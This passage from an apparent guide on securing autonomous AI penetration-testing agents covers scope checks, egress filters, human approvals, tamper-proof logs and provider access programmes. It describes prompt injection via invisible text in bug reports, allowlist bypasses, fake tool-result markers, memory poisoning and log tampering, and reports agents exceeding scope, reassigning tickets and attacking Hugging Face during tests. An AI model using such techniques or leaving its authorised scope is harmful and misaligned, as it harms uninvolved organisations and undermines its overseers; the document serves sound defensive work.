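| Private addresses | A permitted name leads to an internal machine | Block private addresses unless the client has listed them |
| Redirects | A permitted page sends the agent to another company | Check the new address as a separate request |
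| Third-party services | The portal needs an outside login or payment service | List each service separately and permit only the requests the portal needs |
| Time windows | A scan that starts at 5:59 runs past the 6:00 limit | Close all connections at 6:00 by the filter's clock, in the client's time zone |
| Traffic limits | A cap on the total still permits a damaging burst | Limit both the total and the rate, across all workers |

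The client's portal can spare about 80 requests a second. An agent could overload it without exceeding the permitted total of 10,000 requests by sending 500 a second for 20 seconds. At a limit of 40 a second, the same requests would take just over four minutes. David and colleagues' proof of their contract does not cover time windows or per-minute limits, so the firm has to test those rules itself.

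Some letters will still be ambiguous. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* gives the example of a scope that covers every subdomain except "staging". If the agent then finds "internal-staging", the paper proposes having a small model estimate the probability that it is in scope and sending uncertain cases to a person. The example firm can manage with the simpler rule of blocking anything the client hasn't clearly listed and asking about it, though it may lose a few hours of testing while it waits for the answer.

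Neither the model nor the worker may change the rules, because a hostile target could influence both. If either could add an address, a false notice that a service had moved would be enough to extend the test to a stranger's server. In Pasquini and colleagues' design, the model may suggest a change, but only the user can approve it. The policy is in the orchestrator, which the worker can't write to. The firm could also have the egress filter check the client's signature itself, so that even someone who took over the orchestrator could not widen the scope.

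### Checking the tool call

The orchestrator compares each tool call with the rules before passing it on. This check adds almost no overhead and catches a mistyped address immediately. *Agentic Security* (2026) argues that a check outside the model reduces the chance of an out-of-scope call to zero, even if an attacker controls the model, while a scope written in the prompt only makes such calls less likely. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the prompt for a live university network lists 12 address ranges and instructs the agent not to test anything else. Such a list helps a well-behaved model plan, so the firm should keep it in the prompt and also enforce it in software.

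The claim of zero holds only for tool calls that the check intercepts and interprets correctly. An attacker who runs code on the worker can send traffic without making a tool call, which is why the guardrails in Pasquini and colleagues' study failed.

Lists of permitted or forbidden commands are weaker still. The Cloud Security Alliance wants testing agents to have a blocklist of destructive commands that nobody can bypass. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers bypassed a similar control in one of two proprietary AI products they tested in 2025. The product, an assistant that helps to repair software, could run only commands from an approved list, and its developers had banned the risky options they knew about. Some approved commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs, so the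 testers could run whatever they liked.

Pasquini and colleagues see little security value in detailed command rules inside the worker, because the worker holds nothing worth protecting. That is right for the worker's own files, but a short blocklist can still stop a model from deleting a client's database by mistake. The firm should treat the blocklist as a guard against accidents.

### Asking a person

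In the assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a developer approved the agent's work by adding a tag to a bug report. The product's team said that anyone who added the tag was consenting to "any and all actions" that followed. The testers hid instructions in a report by formatting the text to be invisible on the page. The agent read the hidden text, but the developer saw only a harmless report and had no way of knowing what the approval covered.

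An approval screen should therefore show what will run, in plain text with nothing hidden, not just the model's description. The reviewer also needs the address the orchestrator looked up, the source of the information that led to the action, the password the action would use, what it could change, and how to undo it. If the call runs a script, the reviewer must see the script, and the orchestrator must send exactly that copy to the worker.

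The example firm can reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect somebody new:

- exploits that could crash a service or change data
- new targets, and any change to the rules
- messages and forms that reach the client's staff or customers
- use of an administrator's password
- new tools or skills that the agent wants to keep

The list of actions that need human approval has to be short. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who see many permission requests start to accept them without understanding them. It also found that even professional testers disagree about some questions of scope.

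Suppose a firm runs 200 tests a year, each with 500 tool calls, and one call in 1,000 would do harm. Reviewing all 100,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours, and if tired reviewers caught 70% of the 100 harmful calls, they would miss 30. Now suppose the orchestrator sends reviewers only five calls per test, or 1,000 a year, and these include 80 of the harmful calls. At six minutes per call, the work takes 100 hours. If the reviewers catch 95% of those 80, the firm misses 24 harmful calls, 20 of which no reviewer saw. Most of the misses now come from the choice of which actions need approval, so the firm should revise its list whenever an unreviewed action causes trouble.

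An attacker who controls the worker can also bypass the approval step. To prevent this, the firm can make each approval unlock something outside the worker. For example, it could leave the client's database server off the filter's allowlist until a reviewer approves the exploit, then open that one route for ten minutes. An attacker who already controls the worker could then reach the server only while the route is open.

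### The worker and its privileged tools

The worker should hold no secrets, because the operator has to assume that anything in it is public. Keys for model services stay with the orchestrator. If a tool needs a key for an outside service, the orchestrator makes the request and returns only the result. The exception is a password that the agent has to use on the target. The firm limits that risk by using accounts that exist only for one test.

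Each test should also start with a fresh worker, to remove anything an intruder left behind during the previous test. Restarting a container may not be enough. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a platform for building agents, kept files from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's data. The firm can check its own system by leaving a harmless file in a worker, rebuilding the worker and checking whether the file is still there.

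A fresh worker offers little protection during a week-long test. The firm could rebuild it every night, but the agent would lose its login sessions and any tools it had built, and a target that had fooled the agent could probably do so again after the rebuild.

Pasquini and colleagues put each tool that needs extra privileges in a separate container, which they call a privileged worker, and let the model reach it only through a narrow interface. For a port scanner, the model can supply an address, a range of ports and a few common settings. It can't run its own code in the container, and the interface leaves out the scanner's option to run scripts because that would let the model do so.

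An attacker who takes over the ordinary worker then gains none of the extra privileges. But the scanner still has to interpret replies from a hostile target, so a flaw in the scanner could let an attacker in. The design also takes time to build and maintain, because developers must write an interface for each privileged tool and decide which of its features are safe to expose.

### The egress filter

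All traffic from both kinds of worker passes through the egress filter, which allows connections only to listed destinations. This is the most useful control against out-of-scope attacks because it applies the same list whether the traffic results from a model's mistake, a planted instruction or an intruder on the worker. For the client's portal, the list might contain four addresses and one login service.

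Pasquini and colleagues describe the filter as a proxy with a list of domains. An ordinary web proxy can't carry every kind of port scan, so the firm would need both a firewall that checks the address and port of all traffic and a web proxy that reads the site name and request type. David and colleagues point out that low-level controls can't inspect the request type inside encrypted traffic. The proxy therefore has to decrypt the traffic, so it handles the client's passwords and pages in readable form and needs as much protection as the orchestrator.

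The network filter has to cover every channel that can carry data out. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four general-purpose agents and got all of them to message people they had no permission to contact. One of the four, NemoClaw, did so even though it blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses. DNS lookups can also carry data out, so the filter should answer them itself.

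Services that fetch software are another common gap, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one of them. The example firm should install every tool before the test and leave download sites off the list. Its agent will then sometimes lack a tool it could have fetched in seconds, and someone will have to rebuild the worker to add it.

If the filter crashes, traffic should stop. The firm can confirm this by switching the filter off during a trial and checking that the worker loses its connection.

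### Harm at a permitted destination

Pasquini and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls the worker can still do harm through the connections the rules permit. The agent itself can also do harm if it breaks a rule about methods on a server it is allowed to reach.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. In one of its 30 tasks, the agent logs in to a help desk as an ordinary user and tries to read a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing any ticket's owner. Normal access fails, but the agent can find an internal function that reassigns the ticket to its own account. The address is in scope and the login is genuine, so an egress filter that checks destinations would let the request through.

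Allowing only read requests would not help either. In the run printed in the paper, which had no restrictions, the agent sent a type of web request meant for reading, and the server reassigned the ticket anyway. The firm could block the reassignment function at the web proxy, but only if somebody knew about it before the test.

In every task, the agent could reach its goal only by going outside the scope. Eight models stayed within it in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Violations should be rarer when a permitted route exists. The figures also rely partly on an AI judge that sometimes flagged innocent actions. Writing the scope as a formal programme brief instead of a casual message made no significant difference, which suggests that the firm can't solve this problem with better drafting.

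A permitted server can also forward requests to other machines. Some web applications fetch whatever address a visitor supplies, so an agent could make the portal contact a supplier's machine. The firm's filter would detect only a connection to the portal.

The most reliable protections here are those the client sets up. Before the test, the client can make a backup and confirm that it restores correctly, limit what the test accounts can do, and block the portal's own connections to suppliers. The client can also provide a copy of any system it couldn't tolerate losing. These steps take staff time, and a copy may lack the fault the test was meant to find.

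### Results, files and memory

Any output from the worker may be hostile, even if it looks like an ordinary scan. The orchestrator has to treat it as data and never pass it to a program that could execute part of it. Even STRIX, the best-separated product in Pasquini and colleagues' study, marks the start and end of tool results with text, so anything after a fake end marker can reach the model as if the user had written it.

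Pasquini and colleagues replace the shared folder for reports with a single function that copies a named file from the worker to an isolated folder. The firm can scan the file there, have a person approve its release and record the transfer. But a demonstration exploit is supposed to contain attack code, so a malware scanner will either flag every such file or miss the one aimed at the firm's own staff. Staff should therefore open these files only on a disposable machine.

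An agent's memory is harder to control than its skills. An agent seldom creates a new skill, so a person can review each one, but it writes notes to memory too often for that. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automatic check that can reliably replace human judgement, and they call poisoned memory an open problem. They advise operators to share as little memory as possible between tests.

The example firm already plans to load only the current client's notes. This prevents a hostile portal from influencing another client's test, but a false note from Monday can still mislead the agent on Thursday in the same client's test. To check the separation, the firm can plant a distinctive, harmless sentence in one trial client's notes and search for it in the text that the models receive during another trial client's test.

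### Records the worker can't alter

An intruder who controls the worker will want to erase the evidence. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of the four agents they attacked. The orchestrator and the egress filter should therefore write their own logs to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone on the worker change old ones.

dos Santos describes a further safeguard, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone who can replace the whole log could calculate a new and consistent set, so the operator also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals. If the firm did so every ten minutes, an intruder could rewrite at most the last ten minutes undetected. NeuroSploit has the chain of fingerprints, but the outside copy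 exists only as a design.

A complete log is of little use if nobody knows what to look for. Eykholt and colleagues found that existing monitoring raised no alarm during their attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The products also didn't always record the agents' reasoning and actions.

The example firm can automatically check that each connection in the filter's log matches a tool call in the orchestrator's log. If the worker contacts the portal while no call is running, either a tool has left something behind or someone else is using the worker. The check will produce false alarms, since one scan can open thousands of connections and some continue after the tool reports finishing. It will also miss an intruder who acts only while a genuine scan is running.

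The logs will contain client passwords and findings, which makes them worth stealing. The firm should restrict who can read them, remove passwords where it can, and agree a deletion date with each client.

### Stopping, revoking and cleaning up

Someone must be able to stop a test without the model's cooperation. OWASP's *Implementation Guide* recommends a two-phase switch. The system stops taking new actions within five seconds but lets current requests finish, and a forced stop follows at 60 seconds. At 40 requests a second, a scan already under way could send another 2,400 requests in that minute. If the portal is failing, the firm should cut the connection at the egress filter immediately and accept that an interrupted exploit may leave data half changed.

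Several events should stop a test automatically:

- repeated attempts to reach a blocked address
- a slow or failing client service
- use of the decoy key
- a gap in the log or a break in its fingerprints
- lost contact between the filter and the orchestrator

The guide also suggests keeping a running total of the risk of an agent's actions and resetting it to zero after four hours without new risk. An agent that took one risky step every five hours could take 33 in a week without the total ever including more than one. The firm should keep a second total that is not reset during the test.

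Stopping the worker doesn't stop a program the agent has already placed on the client's server or invalidate a stolen password. The firm can revoke its own model keys at once, but only the client can disable the accounts it created for the test. The contract should name someone at the client who can disable them at any hour. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so that person must also end those sessions.

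Revoking access can hinder clean-up, because the firm may need a login to remove the test accounts and files its agent created. The firm can keep a separate account for this, which the agent never uses and the client enables only when needed. A member of staff should then work through the orchestrator's list of changes. If an intruder may have taken over the worker, the list could be incomplete, so the client should compare its systems with the backup from before the test.

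*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* includes a report template with a table for listing items to clean up, their locations and any notes. The example entry is a test account that the client should delete "after fix", since the testers may need it to confirm the repair. An attacker could also use the account while it remains active, so the firm should set an expiry date and try to log in the day after it expires to check that access has ended.

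## Limiting misuse through access checks, monitoring and law

A criminal who runs an agent has no reason to install an egress filter or wait for a reviewer's approval. The controls that still matter are those run by the agent's vendor, the model providers or the authorities, because the criminal can't switch them off. The example firm has to satisfy these controls as a customer and also check its own clients.

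### What the agent's vendor can check

A vendor that hosts the agent on its own servers can check who a customer is, ask for proof that the customer may test a target, limit the number of targets and close the account. The vendor has much less control if it sells a copy to run on the customer's machines. It can make the software ask a licence server for permission before each test, but the server would hold a list of the companies that customers are testing, and a leak would reveal the whole list.

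Vendors usually verify a customer's business registration, the identity of a named person and a means of payment. This deters people who want to stay anonymous and gives the police a starting point for an investigation. A criminal can still pass the check with a shell company, or avoid it by taking over an account the vendor has already approved.

The vendor should check the target separately. It can give the customer a random code to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records. Placing the code shows that the customer controls the site, which is better evidence than a letter of permission, which anyone could forge. But an intruder who controls the site could place the code too. The owner of a domain name can also point it at an IP address that belongs to somebody else, so the vendor has to confirm who holds the address and check again before each scan.

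Some targets, such as an office network, can't display a code. The vendor or the testing firm can phone the owner of such a target on a number it found independently, instead of the one in the letter. At 15 minutes a call, the example firm would spend 50 hours a year on its 200 tests. The calls would expose most forged letters and help honest clients who had listed a supplier's server by mistake. They would not expose a dishonest employee who confirms a test that the company never approved.

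Limits on new targets reduce the harm from customers who get through access checks. The attacker in the largest Cairn campaign tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks. If the vendor had limited each new customer to five new targets a week, that would have required about 80 accounts. Someone stealing an account would look for an older one with a higher limit, so the vendor should ask for a fresh login and a second person's approval when any account suddenly adds targets. If two unrelated customers claim the same portal, the vendor should find out why before either test starts.

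A vendor has to learn of abuse before it can suspend the account responsible. It can send test traffic from published addresses and give a contact for complaints, so that a company under attack can quickly get the test stopped. But a hostile target could use those addresses to recognise the agent and send it false replies. Suspending the wrong account can also do damage by interrupting an authorised exploit halfway through.

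None of these checks affects someone who runs a copy of public code. That person still needs a model, though, and some of the Cairn attackers used models that a provider hosted.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Model providers block certain hacking requests by default but allow some of them for users they have verified. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of access.

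| Tier | Who can apply | Main work unlocked | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

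The example firm would need Red Team Access. It can qualify with one recognised proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. All applicants for this tier must also confirm that they have security measures including background checks and controls on outbound network traffic. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

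Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test clients, the firm needs a separate approval as a managed service, in which its own staff use the model, review the results and give the client only the finished version. That suits the example firm, whose staff already run the control panel and collect the reports. The company that sold the firm its agent would have more trouble, because Anthropic accepts customer-facing products only if they are for defensive work and customers can't direct the model. However, customers of some outside platforms can link their own approved accounts.

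Anthropic's rules on API keys, the stored credentials that let software use a model, are inconsistent. The Red Team Access application checklist requires the firm to replace its keys at least every seven days, but Anthropic's developer console instructions require it to turn keys off. The firm should plan to turn them off, the stricter rule, which may mean changing how its orchestrator logs in.

Every tier still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last of these bans stops only attackers who admit their purpose. The espionage group that used Cairn told its models that its clients had authorised every job.

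The access checks cover the applicant much more than the target. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It requires testing firms to prove who they are and what work they have done. If a criminal client deceived a verified firm with a forged authorisation letter, the firm would still have access to the model.

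OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply for their teams. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and split Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Verified users may still have to wait for the newest abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked exploit creation when it released GPT-6 Astra and promised Daybreak users access to more complex work later.

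OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access permit use only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". A customer may give access only to its own staff, must report suspected misuse immediately, and may not share or sell the capabilities without written consent. It is unclear whether a firm that uses the model to test a client's portal is selling those capabilities, so the example firm should ask for written consent first.

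### What monitoring can see

Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default people review the flags. Organisations exempt from data retention for certain Claude models can also use the programme for internal work without data retention, so Anthropic can see less of what they do. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it keeps no data, especially when customers use them through another company's platform.

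Human review is necessary because attackers are rare among verified users. Suppose 10 of 10,000 accounts belong to attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 100 honest testers. Suspending every flagged account would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but a reviewer who sees only the requests cannot reliably tell whether the target's owner gave permission.

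A provider that hosts all of an agent's models receives the goal, the tool calls and the results that the orchestrator sends back. If its monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each harmful request, an attacker who sends 50 would trigger at least one flag about 99.5% of the time. If the attacker sends that provider only five and divides the rest among other models, the chance that it flags at least one falls to about 41%.

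When an attacker runs an open-weight model themselves, no model provider sees the requests. If they run it on a rented machine, the company that owns the machine may notice the scans or receive complaints from victims, but it normally has no record of what the attacker asked the model to do. Providers could share the target addresses that their monitors flag, which would help them connect the parts of an attack split between them, but would also expose details of honest firms' clients to more companies.

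Little public evidence shows how much misuse these programmes prevent. Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's terms give no figures for attackers rejected or abuse detected, and OpenAI says it does not expect its checks to stop all misuse. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

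After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards in its products would have caught its agents. Its filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe, and the model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI again had the benefit of hindsight. The requests in ExploitGym are also openly for working attacks, whereas a criminal can disguise the purpose of a request.

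Real cases suggest that provider safeguards hinder attackers but do not reliably stop them. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts, but only after the group had begun its attacks. The criminal who attacked online retailers switched to an older Claude model when newer ones refused. Providers could make this harder by adding new safeguards to the older models they still sell.

### The objection that restrictions weaken defenders

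Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse when it investigated the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials recorded in the logs never left the company.

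In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) saw this as evidence of a wider problem, arguing that "the imbalance of model availability is hurting our ability to secure our software". On this view, a restriction mainly affects people who obey it. An attacker can use an open-weight model or trick a hosted one, while an investigator who follows the rules is left without the best tools during an attack.

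The Hugging Face case supports only part of this argument. It shows that safeguards can obstruct an investigation, but not that criminals have better access than defenders, because the attackers were OpenAI's own test agents with reduced safeguards. The Cairn campaigns are better evidence that criminals have this advantage, since those attackers used cheap models and avoided some restrictions. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

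OpenAI argues that defenders should get verified access. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, contended that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Her claim seems too strong, because OpenAI had started its programme in February. But a programme is of little use to a company that applies during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block permitted work even after approval.

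The objection is strongest for incident response. Explaining an attack that has already happened gives most criminals little new ability, so providers could allow this work after lighter checks. They would still need some checks, because an attacker could present someone else's exploit as evidence and ask how it works. The objection is weaker for writing new exploits, because a good answer helps an attacker as much as a tester.

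Restrictions may also lose their value quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities the company's agents showed. If that is right, restrictions mainly give defenders more time, as delaying the release of a new agent does. The example firm should apply for verified access before it urgently needs it and keep an open-weight model ready for investigations.

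### Unauthorised access and good-faith research

The main laws against hacking are older than these agents and depend on permission, whatever tool the attacker uses.

| Jurisdiction | Basic offence | Good-faith security research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors to decline such cases |
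| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990: using a computer to seek access that the person knows is unauthorised | As of December 2025 the Act had no specific defence, though the government was considering one |
| European Union | Directive 2013/40/EU: intentional access without right by breaching a security measure, except in minor cases | Rules differ between member states; Belgium permits research under set conditions |

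Under the UK Act, permission must come from a person entitled to control access to the program or data. A client that rents space on a shared server can therefore consent to a test of its own site, but not of other customers' sites on that server.

The US policy protects researchers only when they access a system solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent victims from suing. If the example firm's agent accidentally accesses a supplier's server during a paid test, that access may not count as good-faith research, so the firm can't rely on the policy to excuse scope errors.

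Some laws also apply to people who supply attack tools. The UK Act makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that it is likely to be used for a computer offence. The EU directive requires that the supplier intend the tool to be used for an offence. A vendor that keeps serving a customer despite good evidence of abuse would therefore be in a worse legal position than a vendor deceived by an applicant.

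### Who may be liable when an agent leaves scope

Nobody can prosecute or sue a model, so liability falls on the people and companies around it. For the basic hacking offences, much depends on what they knew and intended. Suppose the firm's agent misreads an address and scans a supplier's server, even though the staff had taken reasonable precautions. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended unauthorised access. The case changes if an employee sees the alert, realises the server is out of scope and lets the agent continue. Under the UK Act, a person who knows an act is unauthorised can be guilty if they are reckless about whether it will impair a computer, even if they don't intend damage.

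It is harder to predict how courts would treat an operator that expected some violations but didn't know which company the agent would attack. The operator's own trials could become evidence, because a measured violation rate shows both that it took the risk seriously and that it knew the risk existed.

A civil claim doesn't always require proof of intent. The supplier might sue the firm for negligence, and the client might sue it for breach of contract. The US Act also lets some victims sue, often by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. It excludes claims for negligent software design, so the supplier couldn't use it to sue the vendor merely because a scope check was badly designed.

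A revised EU directive on product liability is due to cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for certain kinds of damage, including the loss of private data, but companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An online shop that lost its database to someone using a free open-source agent would therefore have no claim under it.

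Contracts can also shift the cost of misuse to customers. OpenAI makes Trusted Access customers responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability. This seems to apply even if the credentials were stolen. The example firm should check whether its insurance covers such a loss before it accepts these terms.

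The firm's contract with each client should also state who pays if the client lists a wrong address, if the model chooses one, or if the vendor's software fails to block one. The parties can apply this clause only if they know where the address came from, which is another reason to keep source labels and logs that the worker can't alter.

### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is examining OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organisations during tests, but so far it has only requested information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

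Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

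The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Nemko Digital notes that the Commission has disclosed no findings against either company.

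The Act may not cover the companies, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Lawyers argued in October that this exclusion applies to both incidents, since they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers not to assume that the Act exempts all their work.

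The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act uses the phrase for temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on a system's intended use. OpenAI and Anthropic never meant their tests to leave simulated environments.

The status of each model could matter more. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI, was never intended for release, which fits the exclusion well. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model released that month, and OpenAI says these agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The exclusion would be harder to apply to Sol if it was already on the EU market at the time. Even if the companies win this argument, other laws, including those on unauthorised access, will still apply.

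The inquiries concern model developers, so they don't directly affect the example firm. The European Commission describes its views on regulating AI agents as preliminary. A formal decision could still show how well the Commission expects companies to isolate dangerous tests, and the firm's clients might then ask it to meet the same standard.

### Which controls reach which operator

The table assumes that the vendor hosts the agent for the first three kinds of operator, and that the user of public code runs a copy on a separate server.

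| Control | Careless operator | Criminal customer | Account thief | User of public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's identity check | Little effect | Deters some, but a shell company may pass | Fails, because the real owner has already passed | No effect |
| Proof of control over the target | Catches many wrong addresses | Blocks most systems the customer doesn't control | Blocks most new targets | No effect |
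| Limits on targets | Contain a mistake | Force the criminal to open more accounts | Slow the attack if older accounts have limits too | No effect |
| Suspension by the vendor | Stops the test after an alert | Works until the criminal opens another account | Works once someone notices | No effect |
| Verified access | Requires better account security | Keeps out many, but not a dishonest verified firm | Fails if the stolen account has access | No effect on open-weight models |
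| Model provider's safeguards and monitoring | May block some harmful actions | Can block requests or close the account | Can detect unusual use | Work only if the user relies on hosted models |
| Law | Mostly civil claims, unless someone knew of the violation | Prosecution if the police can identify the person | Prosecution of the thief; the account owner may face claims | Prosecution if the police can identify and reach the person |

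## A worked threat model with estimates and tests

The example firm has listed its assets, its sources of harm and its possible controls. To finish the threat model, it has to decide which threats matter most, who is responsible for each, and how to test whether the controls work. It records the answers in a register of six threats. The firm has no incident history yet, so all the likelihoods below are invented.

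### The six entries in order

| Rank | Entry | Worst plausible harm | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile target | Severe: an intruder reaches the firm's machines, or a client relies on a false report | 2 a year | 0.2 to 20 a year |
| 2 | Exposure of client findings | Severe: a stranger reads unrepaired weaknesses from about 49 tests | Once in 20 years | Once in 100 years to once in 2 |
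| 3 | Stolen operator account | Severe: a thief attacks strangers from the firm's addresses | Once in 20 years | Once in 100 years to once in 5 |
| 4 | Compromised gateway | Severe: someone alters commands and copies clients' passwords | Once in 30 years | Once in 200 years to once in 3 |
| 5 | Out-of-scope action | Serious: the agent attacks a company that never agreed to a test | 5 tests a year | 1 to 20 tests a year |
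| 6 | Service damage | Serious: a client's portal fails for an hour | 4 a year | 1 to 10 a year |

The firm ranks entries by harm, then by likelihood. If two are tied, it puts the one with the wider range higher. Multiplying a harm score by a likelihood score would be quicker, but it could give a rare disaster the same result as a frequent nuisance, even though the firm might not survive the disaster.

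The figure for hostile targets includes encounters in which the agent isn't taken over. For this figure, the firm assumes that one client system in 100 contains something designed to harm a testing agent. The entries overlap, since a stolen account or a compromised gateway could also expose client findings. To avoid counting the same event twice, the firm uses the second entry only for direct leaks, such as an open control panel.

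The firm doesn't have to work through the entries in rank order. Trying to open the control panel from an outside connection takes ten minutes and could remove much of the uncertainty about the second entry, so it makes sense to do that on the first day.

### Owners, controls and stopping conditions

| Entry | Owner | Control | Test | Stop work when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile target | Head of infrastructure | A disposable worker without secrets; an independent check of some negative findings | Compromised worker; false replies | Someone uses a decoy key, or the worker opens a connection that matches no tool call |
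| Exposure of client findings | Data protection officer | A private network and login for the panel; deletion of finished tests | A weekly attempt to open the panel from outside | The attempt succeeds |
| Stolen operator account | Head of operations | A fresh login and a second approver for each new target | A colleague with a trial account tries to add one of the firm's own servers without approval | A test starts that nobody on the staff recognises |
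| Compromised gateway | Head of engineering | Direct connections for sensitive tasks; fixed component versions | The firm's own relay swaps one harmless tool call for another | A component's fingerprint changes without a planned update |
| Out-of-scope action | Lead tester | Egress filter | Blocked destination | A probe gets out, or the agent tries the same blocked address three times |
| Service damage | Client manager | One traffic limit for all workers; a client backup | Timed shutdown during a scan of a copy | The portal fails one health check or takes twice as long as usual to reply |

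Each owner needs the authority to stop work without asking the person who sold the test to the client. The register should also state how much work to stop. The firm can stop a single test if its agent keeps trying one blocked address, but it should stop every test that uses the egress filter if a probe gets past that filter.

The condition for service damage is stricter than the published advice. OWASP's *Safety Controls* suggests checking a live system every 60 seconds, asking for a decision if a check fails or the reply time more than doubles, and ending the test automatically after five failed checks in a row. Five checks a minute apart take at least four minutes, in which an agent sending 40 requests a second could send another 9,600 to a portal that is already down. Pausing at the first failure is safer, although the firm will sometimes pause for a fault it didn't cause.

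The gateway test will probably fail, because an address check doesn't detect a changed command sent to the same server. The firm should record that failure in the register, since it is the reason for using direct connections.

### One estimate worked through

Suppose that one tool call in 1,000 goes out of scope, that a busy test makes 5,000 independent calls, and that the egress filter, when running, misses one out-of-scope attempt in 1,000. These inputs are also invented. An escape means that at least one out-of-scope call reaches its destination.

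| Set-up | Calculation | Chance of an escape in one test | Tests affected out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 99.3% | 199 |
| Filter always running | 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.5% | 1 |
| Filter absent in 2% of tests | 0.02 × 99.3% + 0.98 × 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| Absent in 2%, but misses only 1 attempt in 10,000 | 0.02 × 99.3% + 0.98 × 0.05% | 2.0% | 4 |
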